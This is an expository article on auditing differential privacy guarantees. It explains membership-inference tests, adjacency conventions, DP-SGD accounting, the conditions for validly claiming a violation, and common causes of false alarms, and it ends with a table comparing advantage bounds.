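# When a Differential Privacy Audit Can Claim a Violation, and Why False Alarms Happen

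## What a differential privacy guarantee says and what a test can refute

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a randomised algorithm produces. It is a property of the algorithm, not of a particular output. If a hospital publishes the number of its patients with diabetes plus some random noise, nobody can tell from that number alone whether the procedure was differentially private. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which studied a server that answers each query with the true answer plus noise. The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have since used it.

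A privacy audit checks the limit by experiment. The auditor runs the algorithm, attacks its outputs, and reports a violation if the attack succeeds more often than the guarantee allows. Programmers often get differential privacy wrong. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. But some mistakes in an audit make a correct algorithm look broken. Whether a reported violation is real depends on exactly what the algorithm's designers promised.

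### The definition

Call the algorithm under test the mechanism, M. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. The parameter ε limits the factor by which one record can raise the probability of any set of outputs. This limit is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1, and about 2,981 for ε = 8. The parameter δ allows a small further increase in that probability. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publication of the whole dataset, and says it should be negligibly small. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

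The hospital can meet the definition by adding Laplace noise to its count of patients with the diagnosis. The density of Laplace noise falls by the same factor with every unit of distance from its centre, and that factor is e^ε when the scale is 1/ε. Adding or removing one patient shifts the count, and so the centre of the output distribution, by at most one unit, so no output becomes more than e^ε times as likely. Noise of scale 2 therefore gives ε = 0.5. As Vadhan points out, Gaussian noise does not satisfy the pure definition at any ε, because the ratio of densities grows without limit far out in the tail, so it needs a positive δ.

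The words "every set" matter when δ is positive. Vadhan gives the example of a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset together with a random whole number between 1 and 1/δ. Each single output has probability at most δ, so the inequality holds for each one. But it fails for the set of all outputs that contain D, which has probability one under D and zero under D′. An auditor therefore tests sets of outputs.

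### Two senses of "one record"

The definition does not specify what it means for two datasets to differ in one record, and two conventions are common. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under substitute adjacency, the datasets have the same size, and one record in the first is replaced by a different record in the second. Many papers call differential privacy "unbounded" under the first convention and "bounded" under the second.

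Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows that the choice of adjacency can determine whether a finite ε exists. Each respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no question reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. Changing one respondent's true answer from "yes" to "no" lowers the probability of a reported "yes" in that position from 3/4 to 1/4, a factor of three. The survey is therefore differentially private under substitution with ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Under add/remove adjacency, it has no finite ε with δ = 0, because adding a respondent makes the list of answers one entry longer, which anyone who sees the list can detect.

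The noisy count has ε = 0.5 under both add/remove and substitution, since neither kind of change moves the true count by more than one. In a noisy histogram, removing a record lowers one bar by one, but replacing a record can lower one bar and raise another, so noise that gives ε under add/remove gives 2ε under substitution.

Published accounts appear to disagree about whether substitution or add/remove adjacency gives the stronger guarantee. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) describes substitution as generally weaker at equal ε, because it leaves out changes of membership. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as typically twice as strong, because one replacement amounts to a removal and an addition. Each description is right for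 some mechanisms. The survey passes under substitution and fails under add/remove, while the histogram needs twice the noise to reach the same ε under substitution. An audit cannot test an ε without a stated adjacency, and an attack on the wrong kind of dataset pair can seem to refute a guarantee that was never claimed.

Notation can mislead in the same way. Vadhan writes the probability of a truthful answer in randomised response as (1 + ε)/2 and proves privacy only up to a constant factor. In his notation, the survey above has ε = 0.5, but its true ε is 1.10. An auditor who mistook the 0.5 for the guarantee would measure a leak more than twice the supposed limit, even though the survey works as designed.

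### Private model training

Most recent audits concern trained machine-learning models, which are usually trained with differential privacy using DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe one round of DP-SGD in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. The program draws a random batch, including each training example independently with probability q. For each example in the batch, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which that example would move the model. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold C back to length C, which limits how much one example can contribute. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C to mask that limited contribution, usually divides by a batch size, and updates the model.

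Training takes many such rounds, and each leaks a little. The accountant is the calculation that turns the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of rounds into a single claimed ε and δ. The claimed ε depends heavily on how the accountant adds up the rounds. For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives ε = 10, while a better formula gives about 1.62 with a δ of 10⁻⁵. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) takes this formula from earlier work and improves on it. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the same leak. An accountant's ε is proved for an idealised program, and it carries over to the real one only if the code does what the proof assumes.

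### The guarantee as a limit on guessing

The definition covers every pair of neighbours and every set of outputs, which is too many to check directly, so an auditor plays a guessing game on one pair. Let D₀ be a dataset without a certain record and D₁ the same dataset with it. The mechanism runs on one of the two. A membership inference attack is any rule that looks at the output and guesses whether the record was in the data, answering "member" or "non-member". The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it answers "member" when the dataset was D₁, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it answers "member" when the dataset was D₀.

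Now let S be the set of outputs on which the attack answers "member". Then TPR is Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] and FPR is Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S], and the definition gives at once

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with the datasets swapped, and for the set of outputs on which the attack answers "non-member". That yields the mirror inequality

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

The first condition keeps the attack from catching many members with few false positives. The mirror condition keeps it from clearing many non-members while missing few members. Kairouz and colleagues prove that requiring both conditions for all neighbouring pairs and all sets S is equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits this interpretation to them and to earlier work by Wasserman and Zhou in 2010.

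The derivation holds for any attack method. The attacker may know both datasets in full, may have chosen them, and may use any amount of computation on the output. Any score computed from the output obeys the same limit as the output itself. An auditor therefore need not worry that an attack is unfairly strong, because no attack of this kind has true error rates beyond the limit if the mechanism keeps its guarantee.

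However, the limit applies only to what the output adds. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) use the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads it learns something about every smoker, including those who took part. Differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without any one participant. In the guessing game, D₀ and D₁ differ in only one record, and the attack has no information about which one was used except the output.

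Some numbers show how tight the limit is. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the two inequalities together allow at most these true positive rates:

| FPR | Highest TPR at ε = 1 | Highest TPR at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.298 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.9997 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.9997 |
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.9997 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.9998 |

A moderately good attack would break the guarantee at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 an attack would need either a false positive rate or a miss rate below about one in 3,000. An attack that catches 90% of members with 1% false positives is therefore compatible with ε = 8, though it may well be a serious problem for the people in the data.

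### From error rates to ε

Turned round, the inequalities become lower bounds on ε. If an attack has certain error rates, then any ε the mechanism satisfies, at the given δ, must be at least

ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and also at least ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)).

If TPR is no larger than δ, the first expression gives no bound. An auditor uses the larger of the two values. With δ = 10⁻⁵, an attack with TPR 0.30 and FPR 0.05 gives 1.79 from the first expression and 0.31 from the mirror. If those are the attack's true rates, a claim of ε = 1 is false, but a claim of ε = 2 is not refuted. For an attack with TPR 0.95 and FPR 0.30, the first expression gives 1.15 and the mirror gives 2.64, so an auditor who computed just the first would miss a violation of ε = 2.

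The hospital's count shows the same thing in a mechanism whose ε is known. The count is 100 without a certain patient and 101 with, and the noise has scale 2, so ε is 0.5. If the attack answers "member" whenever the published number is above 101, its TPR is 0.5 and its FPR is 0.303, and the first expression gives exactly 0.5. With the cut-off at 95, the TPR rises to 0.975 and the FPR to 0.959. The first expression then drops to 0.017, while the mirror gives exactly 0.5. The cut-off halfway between the two counts, at 100.5, makes the fewest mistakes overall but yields only 0.45 on either expression, so the most accurate attack does not always give the largest lower bound on ε. No cut-off yields more than 0.5, because the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5.

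### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A differential privacy guarantee must hold for all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs. One counterexample therefore refutes it, but no number of failed attempts to find one can prove it.

Suppose a programmer at the hospital sets the noise scale to 1 instead of 2. The attack with its cut-off at 101 now has TPR 0.5 and FPR 0.184, which gives ε ≥ 1. This one pair of datasets is enough to refute the claimed ε of 0.5. But suppose the auditor had tested with a patient who does not have the diagnosis. Adding that patient leaves the count at 100, so the two output distributions are identical and no attack can tell them apart. The audit would find no violation, even though the mechanism has the same error.

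Something similar happened in a real audit. D'Silva and colleagues tested the public code of PrivDPR, a program that takes in a network and releases a synthetic one, with a claimed ε of 0.1. Two networks are neighbours here if they differ only in the links of a single node. In one pair, the first network's only links joined a hub to every other node, and the second had the same nodes but no links. The program consistently released a non-empty network for the first and an empty one for the second. To address the objection that nobody publishes an empty network, D'Silva and colleagues also built less extreme pairs, including some in which the changed links were under a tenth of the total, and took two more from real social networks. On all six of these pairs, an attack that counted the links in the released network gave a lower bound above 0.1, each at 99% confidence. On one of the six, an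 attack that used the highest PageRank score, a measure of how central a node is, found no violation.

The same is true of model training. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a test with three deliberate errors in DP-SGD, each of which raised the true ε from the claimed 8 to between 12 and 22. An auditing method by Steinke and colleagues detected none of the errors, a method by Mahloujifar and colleagues detected two, and the paper's own method detected all three.

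An audit that finds no violation does not show, at any level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies its guarantee. D'Silva and colleagues say so, but Annamalai and colleagues write that programmers and clients can be assured of this at some level of confidence if the auditor fails to find a violation. A confidence level of 99% limits how often the audit's lower bound exceeds the true ε, but not how far below the true ε it may fall. With a poorly chosen record or a weak attack, the bound can fall to zero. Annamalai and colleagues in effect concede this elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that an audit which passes programs leaking twice their limit would be of little use for finding bugs.

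A successful refutation shows only that this implementation does not satisfy this ε and δ under this adjacency. The mechanism may still satisfy some larger ε. A test of outputs alone also cannot locate the fault, which could be in the noise, the clipping, the accountant or somewhere else in the code. This is the main reason Cebere and colleagues prefer to look inside the program.

### False positives and false alarms

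Two kinds of error are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls both "false alarms". A false positive is an error of the attack, which labels a record "member" when it was not in the data. A false alarm is an error of the audit, which reports a violation by a mechanism that keeps its guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues, and *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), use "false alarm" for the attack's error, while Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, use it for the audit's.

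An attack's false positive rate does not determine the audit's false alarm rate. The attack on the hospital's count had a false positive rate of 30%, which is acceptable because the auditor measures false positives and the formula takes them into account, but an audit with a false alarm rate of 30% would be worthless. A low false positive rate doesn't make an audit safe either. If an attack produces no false positives in 20 runs, the ratio has zero in the denominator, and the resulting infinite "lower bound" on ε can raise a false alarm about a mechanism that satisfies its guarantee.

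### Five conditions for claiming a violation

The formulas for ε use the true probabilities on a pair of neighbouring datasets, but an auditor has only counts from an experiment. The auditor computes a lower bound on ε from those counts and, if it exceeds the claimed ε, concludes that the mechanism violates its guarantee. This conclusion follows, up to the audit's chosen error probability, if five conditions hold.

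1. The datasets are neighbours in the sense the claim specifies. Otherwise the attack may exceed a limit that the guarantee never set for that pair, as counting the entries does with randomised response.

2. The outputs come from the mechanism the claim describes. Otherwise the auditor measures one algorithm and passes judgement on another, a danger Wang and colleagues document for DP-SGD, where many proofs and audits stop at the noisy sum of gradients although the training code goes on to divide that sum by a number that can itself depend on the data.

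3. The limit on the attack follows from the guarantee in the experiment the auditor actually performed. Otherwise the attack can beat the limit without learning anything from the output, for instance when a record's own features predict whether it is a member, a case for which *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) derives a looser limit.

4. The auditor fixes the attack rule independently of the data that score it. Otherwise the reported rule is partly the one that luck favoured, which Dorseuil and colleagues found to be a common fault in published audits that try several cut-offs and report the best.

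5. The error estimates allow for the size of the sample and for any dependence within it. Otherwise chance can pass for leakage, as it can when an auditor keeps running the mechanism until the result looks like a violation, a practice that *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) warns against.

Extra runs reduce the errors that come from chance, but they do not correct an audit that uses the wrong neighbours, the wrong mechanism or the wrong limit. They make the false alarm more convincing, because the attack really does succeed. For example, an auditor who tests randomised response by adding a respondent will guess correctly every time whether the respondent was added, and after a million runs will be extremely confident of a violation that does not exist.

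## Fixing the claim under test: which datasets, which mechanism, which output

An auditor needs more than a value of ε to know which experiment to run. A testable claim might be that training satisfies (1, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy for datasets that differ by one added or removed training example, when each batch includes each example independently with probability 0.01 and the attacker sees every intermediate model. This claim fixes the adjacency relation, the unit of protection, the sampling scheme and the attacker's view.

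Published work often leaves out parts of the claim under test. Annamalai and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on auditing and found several important ones that never state their adjacency relation. They suggest that researchers attach an "Auditing Card" with these details and the confidence level.

### Replacing a record is two changes

Most software for private training computes ε for add/remove adjacency. Suppose an auditor instead replaces a record z with another record z′. Call the two datasets D and D′, and let D⁻ be the dataset with neither record. D and D′ are both neighbours of D⁻, so the definition applies twice:

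Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ.

A mechanism that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy under add/remove therefore satisfies it under substitution with parameters (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). The increase in δ is easy to overlook, but it can be large. If δ = 10⁻⁵, it grows to a harmless 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at ε = 1 and to about 0.03 at ε = 8, which is far too large for a probability of catastrophic failure.

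At a fixed δ, the substitute ε can be more than twice the add/remove ε. For example, one step of training on the full dataset might clip each gradient to length at most C and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation C to the sum. Adding or removing a record then moves the sum by at most C, which gives ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If a record is replaced, and the old and new gradients both have length C and point in opposite directions, the sum moves by 2C, which gives ε = 10.0 at the same δ.

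Suppose an attack on this pair measures the noisy sum along the canary's gradient, in units of C, after subtracting the other records' known contributions. The result is centred at 1 when the data contains z and at −1 when it contains z′. If the attack answers "z" whenever the result is above 2, it does so with probability 0.159 when z was in the data and 0.00135 when z′ was. These probabilities give a lower bound on ε of 4.77. An auditor who compares this with 4.38 will report a violation even though the program works correctly.

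*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) makes this comparison on DP-SGD with five pairs of canaries. In the most artificial pair, z always contributes a gradient of length C, z′ contributes its exact opposite, and every other record contributes nothing. Another pair, adapted from *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), keeps the real training data but inserts the two opposed gradients directly, in the model parameter that changes least during training. The other three pairs change only an input record. They replace the target with a synthetic example whose gradient opposes the target's, a mislabeled copy of the target, or the real example from outside the training set whose gradient is most nearly opposite to the target's.

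With the artificial pair, the measured ε across 25,000 runs of 500 steps exceeded the add/remove accountant's figure and stayed close to the substitute accountant's. Pradhan and colleagues then fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 CIFAR-10 images, training 2,500 models for each audit. All four remaining designs gave an ε above the add/remove figure when each batch included a large share of the data. The excess shrank at lower sampling rates, most of all for the input canaries. When they trained a network from scratch on shopping records, the ε measured with planted gradients was still close to the substitute figure, but the ε measured with input canaries never exceeded the add/remove figure.

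The size of the excess is less certain than its direction, because Pradhan and colleagues converted the attack's two error rates into ε with a shortcut that assumes a Gaussian relation between them. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, prove that this assumption can fail when training uses sampled batches or when the attacker sees only the final model.

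The phrase "violations of add/remove DP guarantees" in Pradhan and colleagues' discussion is too strong. The two datasets in each audit are two changes apart, and for such a pair the add/remove guarantee allows 2ε and a larger δ. The measurements match the substitute accountant's predictions for a correct implementation.

They have good reason to think the mismatch still matters. An attacker may already know that somebody is in the data and want to learn that person's diagnosis, or the label attached to their record. The attacker then has to tell two versions of a record apart, which is the substitution problem. Opacus, a widely used library, does its accounting under add/remove, so a practitioner who reads its ε as a limit on what others can infer about a label will overestimate the protection. An auditor who finds this should report that the developer chose the wrong guarantee for the purpose,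 although the code may be correct.

To fix this, an auditor can build the pair of datasets from the adjacency relation in the claim. When Cebere and colleagues test software libraries, they remove randomly chosen records or add new ones for an add/remove claim, and combine a removal with an addition for a substitution claim. If the code requires datasets of equal size, an auditor of an add/remove claim can replace the canary with a null record that contributes nothing. This relation is called zero-out adjacency, and Pradhan and colleagues describe its guarantees as equivalent in meaning to those of add/remove.

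### What counts as one record

The auditor also has to know what the developer means by a record. In language modelling, a record is usually a fixed-length sequence of text, and under a record-level claim neighbouring datasets differ in one such sequence. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that users with more records then get weaker protection. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) notes that a single user may contribute many thousands of training examples, so it defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in all of one user's examples.

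Suppose a developer claims ε = 0.5 per record, with δ = 0, and an auditor plants a document of 1,024 tokens. If the program cuts text into sequences of 128 tokens, the document becomes eight records, and the claim allows ε up to 4 for the whole document. With sequences of 32 tokens, it becomes 32 records, and the claim allows ε up to 16. A measured ε of 3 would not refute the claim in either case, but it would refute a user-level claim of ε = 0.5, which treats the whole document as one unit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) warns that sequence lengths of 32 and 128 give substantially different privacy at the same ε and δ.

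False alarms can also arise when the tested text appears elsewhere in the data. If a canary phrase also occurs in other records, or a family secret occurs in the messages of five relatives, a model can reproduce it without breaking its guarantee for any one of them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) raises this as an objection to differential privacy for language data, because private information can span several people's contributions and so remain when one person's data is withheld. That may be a serious objection to using the model, but neither it nor a striking example of a secret the model repeats shows that the claimed ε is wrong.

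### Ten copies of a canary

Auditors often duplicate a canary on purpose, because a single copy leaves only a faint trace. The guarantee then weakens by a known amount. If two datasets differ in k records, an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism satisfies

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Under group privacy, a claim of ε = 0.5 with δ = 0 allows a privacy loss of up to 5 between datasets that differ by ten copies of a canary. If an attack detects the ten copies with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.03, the ratio is 20 and the lower bound on that loss is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. This is six times the claimed ε but below the limit of 5, so it does not violate the claim. Dividing by ten gives a lower bound of only 0.3 on the ε for one record.

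In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) inserted one, two, four or eight copies of a poisoned training point and divided the resulting lower bound on ε by the number of copies. With 500 runs on each dataset and 99% confidence, the highest lower bound possible with one copy is 4.54, even if the attack never errs. With eight copies, the division reduces that maximum to 0.57.

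Simple division is also correct only when δ = 0. For ten copies and δ = 10⁻⁵, the second term in the formula is 0.002 at ε = 0.5 and 0.13 at ε = 1. At ε = 2 it exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any result. When δ is positive, an auditor has to solve the full inequality for ε, as Jagielski and colleagues explain in an appendix, or get a tighter group bound from the mechanism's own accountant.

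If one coin toss decides whether a whole set of canaries goes into the data, the two datasets differ by the whole set, even if the canaries are all different. Modi and colleagues added either all or none of 500 mislabelled pictures to CIFAR-10, trained with ε = 10, and got a lower bound on ε of 3.54. When they instead chose at random which of 500 such pictures to include in a single run, the bound was 0.20. If the training claim had been ε = 1, the 3.54 would have looked like a violation, although the datasets differed by 500 records. They call the 3.54 a measure of group privacy and warn that dividing it by 500 does not formally give a one-record figure.

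For some mechanisms, kε overstates how much a group of k changed records can leak. PATE trains separate "teacher" models on disjoint shares of the data and publishes a noisy tally of their votes. If all k records fall in one teacher's share, they can change only that teacher's vote. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) therefore applies the single-record guarantee, ε, to the whole group. An auditor can use this to build a stronger canary from several records and still test against ε, as long as the program puts all of them in the same teacher's share.

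### Forcing the canary into every batch

DP-SGD owes much of its small ε to chance, since most batches leave any given record out. The saving is easy to derive for one step with δ = 0. Let P₀(S) be the probability of an output in S when the canary is absent from the batch, and P₁(S) the probability when it is present. Suppose the step satisfies ε₀ without any sampling, so that P₁(S) ≤ e^ε₀ · P₀(S). If the canary is in the dataset and enters the batch with probability q, the output falls in S with probability

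(1 − q) · P₀(S) + q · P₁(S) ≤ (1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) · P₀(S).

The step with sampling therefore has ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)), the formula in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018). The same calculation with the datasets swapped gives a smaller number. For ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01, the claimed ε is ln(1 + 0.01(e − 1)), or about 0.017.

Now suppose an auditor forces the canary into every batch, rather than waiting for it to be sampled about once in a hundred steps. The attack achieves a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.27, which gives a lower bound of 0.8 on ε. This is 47 times the claimed ε, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the step has ε = 1 when the canary is always included. With the original sampling, the same attack would have had a TPR of 0.99 × 0.27 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.2733 and a lower bound of 0.012, which is within the claim.

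The forced experiment can still be useful if the auditor compares its result with 1. A result above 1 would show that the step does not satisfy its ε₀, perhaps because the program adds too little noise.

Sampling can also lose its effect in less obvious ways. In a 2021 audit, Nasr and colleagues assumed a learning rate of zero on every step whose batch lacked the canary. Pradhan and colleagues chose not to, because this discounts the effect of subsampling. In 500 steps at a sampling rate of 0.0625, a canary appears about 31 times. The noise from all 500 steps together is about 22 times that of one step, but the noise from 31 steps is only 5.6 times that of one step, so setting the learning rate to zero on the other steps would make the canary stand out four times as clearly. A learning rate that depends on which records the batch contains also reveals information that the accountant assumes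 is secret.

To plant a gradient, an auditor has to alter DP-SGD so that it accepts one from outside. The auditor is still testing the original claim if the planted gradient is no longer than C and enters each batch at the claimed sampling rate. This is because the proof allows a record to have any gradient, provided the program clips it to length C.

How the program draws its batches matters as well as how often it picks each record. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order, so that every record appears exactly once per pass. Modi and colleagues point out that the formula for independent sampling does not formally apply to shuffled batches, though it is commonly used for them with the average sampling rate. An auditor who switches to shuffling for speed is testing an algorithm that the proof does not describe, but if the developer made the switch, the fault is in the claim.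 Sampling with replacement also needs its own analysis, because one record can enter the same batch several times. The bound in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* therefore adds up a group-privacy term for each possible number of copies.

### What the attacker may see

Auditors often describe an attacker's access as "white-box" or "black-box", but Modi and colleagues found that the literature uses these terms inconsistently. They instead ask separately whether the attacker sees the models from throughout training or only the final one, and whether the attacker can choose the canary's gradient or only the input.

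An auditor testing the usual DP-SGD claim may read every intermediate model, because the accountant's ε covers all of them together. The proof in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) bounds the leak from the complete list of outputs, one per step, where each step may depend on earlier outputs. The bound also holds for the final model alone, since discarding the other outputs cannot hurt privacy. If an attack on the intermediate models gives a lower bound larger than ε, the training program does not satisfy its claimed ε, but this alone does not show that the final model leaks as much.

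Some proofs give a smaller ε only if the developer keeps the intermediate models secret. An auditor who reads those models is not testing that claim. But secrecy doesn't automatically give a smaller ε. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a worst-case loss function for which the ordinary DP-SGD bound is already tight for the final model alone. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, the participants usually see the intermediate updates anyway.

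The proof does not cover an auditor who knows the random seed, because the definition of differential privacy takes probabilities over the mechanism's own randomness, and the seed determines the noise. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example publishes a count of 102.3. An auditor with the seed can regenerate the noise, 1.3, and subtract it to get the true count of 101. This attack recovers the exact count at any noise scale, so its success doesn't show whether the scale was right.

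A fixed seed can cause the same problem by accident. If the auditor's test script uses one seed to make the experiment repeatable, every run without the canary gives one output and every run with it gives another, so the attack appears flawless. Pradhan and colleagues changed the seed for each run.

The model's starting weights are an exception. Jagielski and colleagues note that the existing proofs hold for any fixed starting weights, so an auditor may use the same ones every time, which makes the canary easier to detect. In one of their tests on pictures of clothing, with a claimed ε of 4, the lower bound was 0.75 with fixed starting weights and 0.20 with the usual random ones.

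Logs can also contain information that had no noise added to it. A line that gives the exact number of training records reveals whether the canary was included under add/remove adjacency, though not under substitution, where the dataset's size is public. The average loss on the training data is worse, because an attacker who has the model and knows all the other records can calculate what the average would be without the canary and compare.

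Preprocessing is harder to spot because it happens before DP-SGD starts. Suppose a program divides every income in the data by the largest one, which is 100,000. If the auditor adds a canary with an income of 1,000,000, every other scaled value shrinks tenfold. The two datasets that reach DP-SGD then differ in every record, so its guarantee for neighbouring datasets does not apply to them. Modi and colleagues raise the same concern about filters that remove outliers using statistics of the whole dataset. Their own filter scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, then drops a fixed number of the highest-scoring records. They prove that neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after this filtering. If a claim covers only the training step, the auditor should create the pair of neighbouring datasets after preprocessing.

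Seeds, logs and preprocessing can each lead to a false alarm or a real finding, depending on what the developer released and claimed. If the hospital keeps its seed on an internal server and the auditor uses it, the result is a false alarm, because the claim doesn't cover an attacker who has the seed. If the hospital prints the seed in the appendix of its report, any reader can remove the noise, and the report as a whole does not satisfy the claimed ε. A developer who claims ε for everything from the raw data onwards is also responsible for privacy loss in preprocessing. When the finding is real, the auditor should name the release that breaks the claim. The hospital needs to stop publishing its seed, because readers who have it could remove any added noise too.

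## Membership advantage and the Yeom et al. bound

An auditor who has settled on a claim to test needs a measure of the attack's success and a limit to compare it with. Papers on membership inference often report a single number, the membership advantage, which is the attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and an attack that never errs has an advantage of 1. Yeom et al. (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that no attack on an ε-differentially private learning algorithm can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. Later papers found smaller limits, which can expose more violations but also make a false alarm more likely when an auditor applies them to the wrong number or the wrong pair of datasets.

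### The experiment

The experiment starts from a probability distribution over records, such as all the patients a hospital might treat. It has four steps:

1. Draw n records independently from the distribution and train a model on them.
2. Flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, pick one of the n training records at random. On tails, draw a fresh record from the distribution.
4. Give the attacker the record and the model, and ask how the coin fell.

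Yeom and colleagues define the advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. Since the coin is fair, the attack's accuracy is

½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ · (TPR − FPR),

so this definition agrees with TPR minus FPR. An accuracy of 75% is an advantage of 0.5.

The fresh record in step 3 is drawn from the whole distribution, so it may match a training record. If such matches were excluded, common records would appear more often as members than as non-members, and an attacker could exploit this without looking at the model. Drawing from the whole distribution makes the record by itself independent of the coin, so any advantage has to come from the model. It also means an attacker cannot quite reach an advantage of 1 if records can repeat.

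This game uses a different training set each time, unlike the earlier guessing game, so the advantage is an average over training sets, records and the randomness of training.

### Why the advantage is at most e^ε − 1

Let D = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training set and z′ a fresh record. The TPR is the probability that the attack outputs "member" when given a random training record zᵢ and a model trained on D. The FPR is the probability that it outputs "member" when given z′ and a model trained on D.

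The proof first rewrites the FPR. The records z₁, …, zₙ and z′ are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping the names of zᵢ and z′ changes no probability. After the swap, the attack receives zᵢ and a model trained on D⁽ⁱ⁾, which is D with zᵢ replaced by z′. The FPR therefore equals the probability that the attack outputs "member" for zᵢ when the model is trained on D⁽ⁱ⁾. This is the only step that uses the independent draws, and it fails when members and non-members come from different populations.

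Both rates now concern the same record, and the two training sets differ by one replacement. Yeom and colleagues define differential privacy by substitution, so D and D⁽ⁱ⁾ are neighbours. For any fixed choice of records, the models on which the attack answers "member" for zᵢ are at most e^ε times as likely under D as under D⁽ⁱ⁾. Averaging over all choices gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, and so

advantage = TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR ≤ e^ε − 1.

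The last step holds because the FPR cannot exceed 1. (The published proof counts "non-member" answers instead, so its last step bounds the miss rate by 1. Otherwise it is the mirror image of this one.)

### Two sharper bounds

The last step loosens the bound considerably. An attack has an FPR of 1 only if it labels every non-member a member, and then its advantage cannot be above zero.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, start from the inequality with δ, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranged, it gives FPR ≥ e^(−ε) · (TPR − δ), and so

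advantage ≤ TPR − e^(−ε) · (TPR − δ) = (1 − e^(−ε)) · TPR + δe^(−ε) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ).

This time the slack comes from setting the TPR to 1.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, avoid both kinds of slack by using the mirror inequality as well. They write the two conditions as

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ and FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ.

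Adding them gives (1 + e^ε) · (1 − advantage) ≥ 2(1 − δ), which rearranges to

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

This derivation assumes a fixed pair of datasets. To extend it to the experiment of Yeom and colleagues, we assume the attacker knows both candidate records and all the other training data. The bound holds for every pair of datasets this attacker might face, so it also holds on average. An attacker with less information can do no better, so the same average bound applies to the attacker in the original experiment.

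The table below gives the three bounds for δ = 0. Its last column converts the tightest one into accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely.

| ε | Yeom: e^ε − 1 | Erlingsson: 1 − e^(−ε) | Humphries: (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.393 | 0.245 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 6.389 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 88.1% |

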